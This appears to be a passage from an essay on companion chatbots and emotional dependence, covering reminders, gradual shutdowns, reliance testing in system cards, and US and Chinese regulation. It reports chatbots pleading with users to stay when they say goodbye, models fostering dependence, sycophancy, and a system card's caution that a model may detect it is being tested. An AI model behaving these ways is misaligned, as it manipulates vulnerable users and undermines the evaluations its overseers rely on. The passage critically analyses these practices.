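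The paper makes an argument and doesn't report a trial. Its two claims about attachment are in tension, since a reminder that hurts might also drive some people away from the app. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose all reminders, but they want research on when to send them and when to pause them. A notice before the first conversation would inform people who don't know the chatbot isn't human, with little risk to those who do. A notice during a conversation about a bereavement would be much less informative and may come at the worst moment.

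### Gradual withdrawal

When a companion chatbot has to change or close, its developer could announce a date, reduce contact in steps, and let users save their conversations and say goodbye. The idea comes from psychotherapy. Advance warning reduced the sense of loss in the experiment that Do and colleagues cite, but a warning is only one part of a gradual ending.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend endings that the user starts and that are clearly final. In the forum posts they studied, some people who saw a new model version as their companion's death still kept trying to repair the companion. A version that fades over several weeks might give them more time to try. If the fading were badly designed, it would produce something close to Kelly's "zombie AI", which remains available but has lost its personality.

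Tapering could also help people who want to use a chatbot less even though it isn't shutting down. An app might let users set a daily limit that falls over time, such as 30 minutes this month and 15 the next. The limit would do little good if the app sent messages pleading with users to stay each time they reached it.

### Testing before release

OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance before it releases a model. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and achieved a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations.

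The addendum introduced a test called "Emotional Reliance", in which a language model grades each reply on whether it breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. OpenAI then added the test to its standard checks, and in the card for GPT-5.1 it describes the test conversations as representative of difficult ones from real use. Because the examples are deliberately hard, the failure rate doesn't show how often ordinary users would see a bad reply.

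Anthropic groups its tests differently. Its post on protecting users' wellbeing focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results comparable to those of Opus 4.8 in several areas, including user wellbeing. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the combined results for usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity as mixed compared with Mythos 5. A combined result like this doesn't show whether a model has become more or less likely to encourage dependence.

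OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider signs that the model detected it was being tested. The same caution applies to tests of emotional reliance.

Nguyen and colleagues raise a problem specific to relationships, which is that most safety tests judge one reply at a time. Suppose a model's replies pass 99% of the time and a user receives 200 of them in a month. If failures are independent,

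chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Every reply in a conversation can seem acceptable on its own while the conversation as a whole slowly draws the user away from other people. This is a greater danger than a single bad reply, which may do no harm. For example, "I'm glad you told me" is a kind response to a secret, but it may have a different effect on the fiftieth evening that the user has cancelled plans to stay in and chat. To detect this, a developer would have to grade whole conversation histories, simulated or real, instead of separate replies.

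### What the law requires

New York and California both require companion chatbots to give users reminders. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers users of all ages. At the start of an interaction, an operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, though it need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the operator must repeat the reminder at least every three hours. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

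California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. They must publish their procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

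The repeated three-hour reminders would hardly ever have appeared in the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, where even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. They would reach people who chat all evening, who are more likely to be dependent and perhaps more likely to be isolated. Neither law specifically bans the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found.

China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like interactive services, published in December 2025. The draft would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and forbid providers from designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence. Services that offer emotional companionship would have to provide an easy way to exit and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. Providers would also have to give notice before withdrawing a feature. The final rules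 may differ, and a ban on a design goal is hard to enforce when a company can describe the same feature as good service.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they earn money from engagement, how they test for harm to children and teenagers, and how they approve characters. This type of inquiry sets no rules, but it can reveal internal data on use and harm that outside researchers rarely see.

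### Protection and the freedom to choose

The case for protection is strongest for children. Nguyen and colleagues describe *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide, had come to regard a Character.AI chatbot as his romantic partner and had withdrawn from life offline. We can't tell from one case how often chatbots contribute to such deaths. But children have less experience judging relationships than adults do, and most societies already restrict what companies may sell to them.

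Adults can also find it hard to choose freely when a product uses their politeness or curiosity to influence them. Shi and colleagues found that people's preferences moved towards AI after they had personal conversations assigned by the researchers. Someone who tries an AI companion for a week may therefore come to want something she would not have chosen at the start. Friendships and hobbies also change what people want, so a change in preferences alone doesn't justify interfering.

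Defenders of adults' freedom can point out that trials have detected little or no average harm. De Freitas notes that in the 21-day Replika trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which makes it harder to call companions inherently addictive. Nguyen and colleagues accept that affection for an AI can be meaningful without damaging a person's wellbeing or autonomy. A widow who enjoys an evening chat may reasonably resent a regulator who makes her companion colder because other people use theirs excessively.

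The remedies interfere with that freedom to very different degrees. Banning companions from pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye helps people leave when they want to, and requiring notice before a shutdown limits only the company's flexibility. Making every companion less warm would take away what many adults came for and reduce attachment only slightly on average. Applying stricter rules only to minors avoids most of this conflict, but a company has to know who is a minor to apply them reliably. Adults may then have to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document, to an app that holds their most private conversations.
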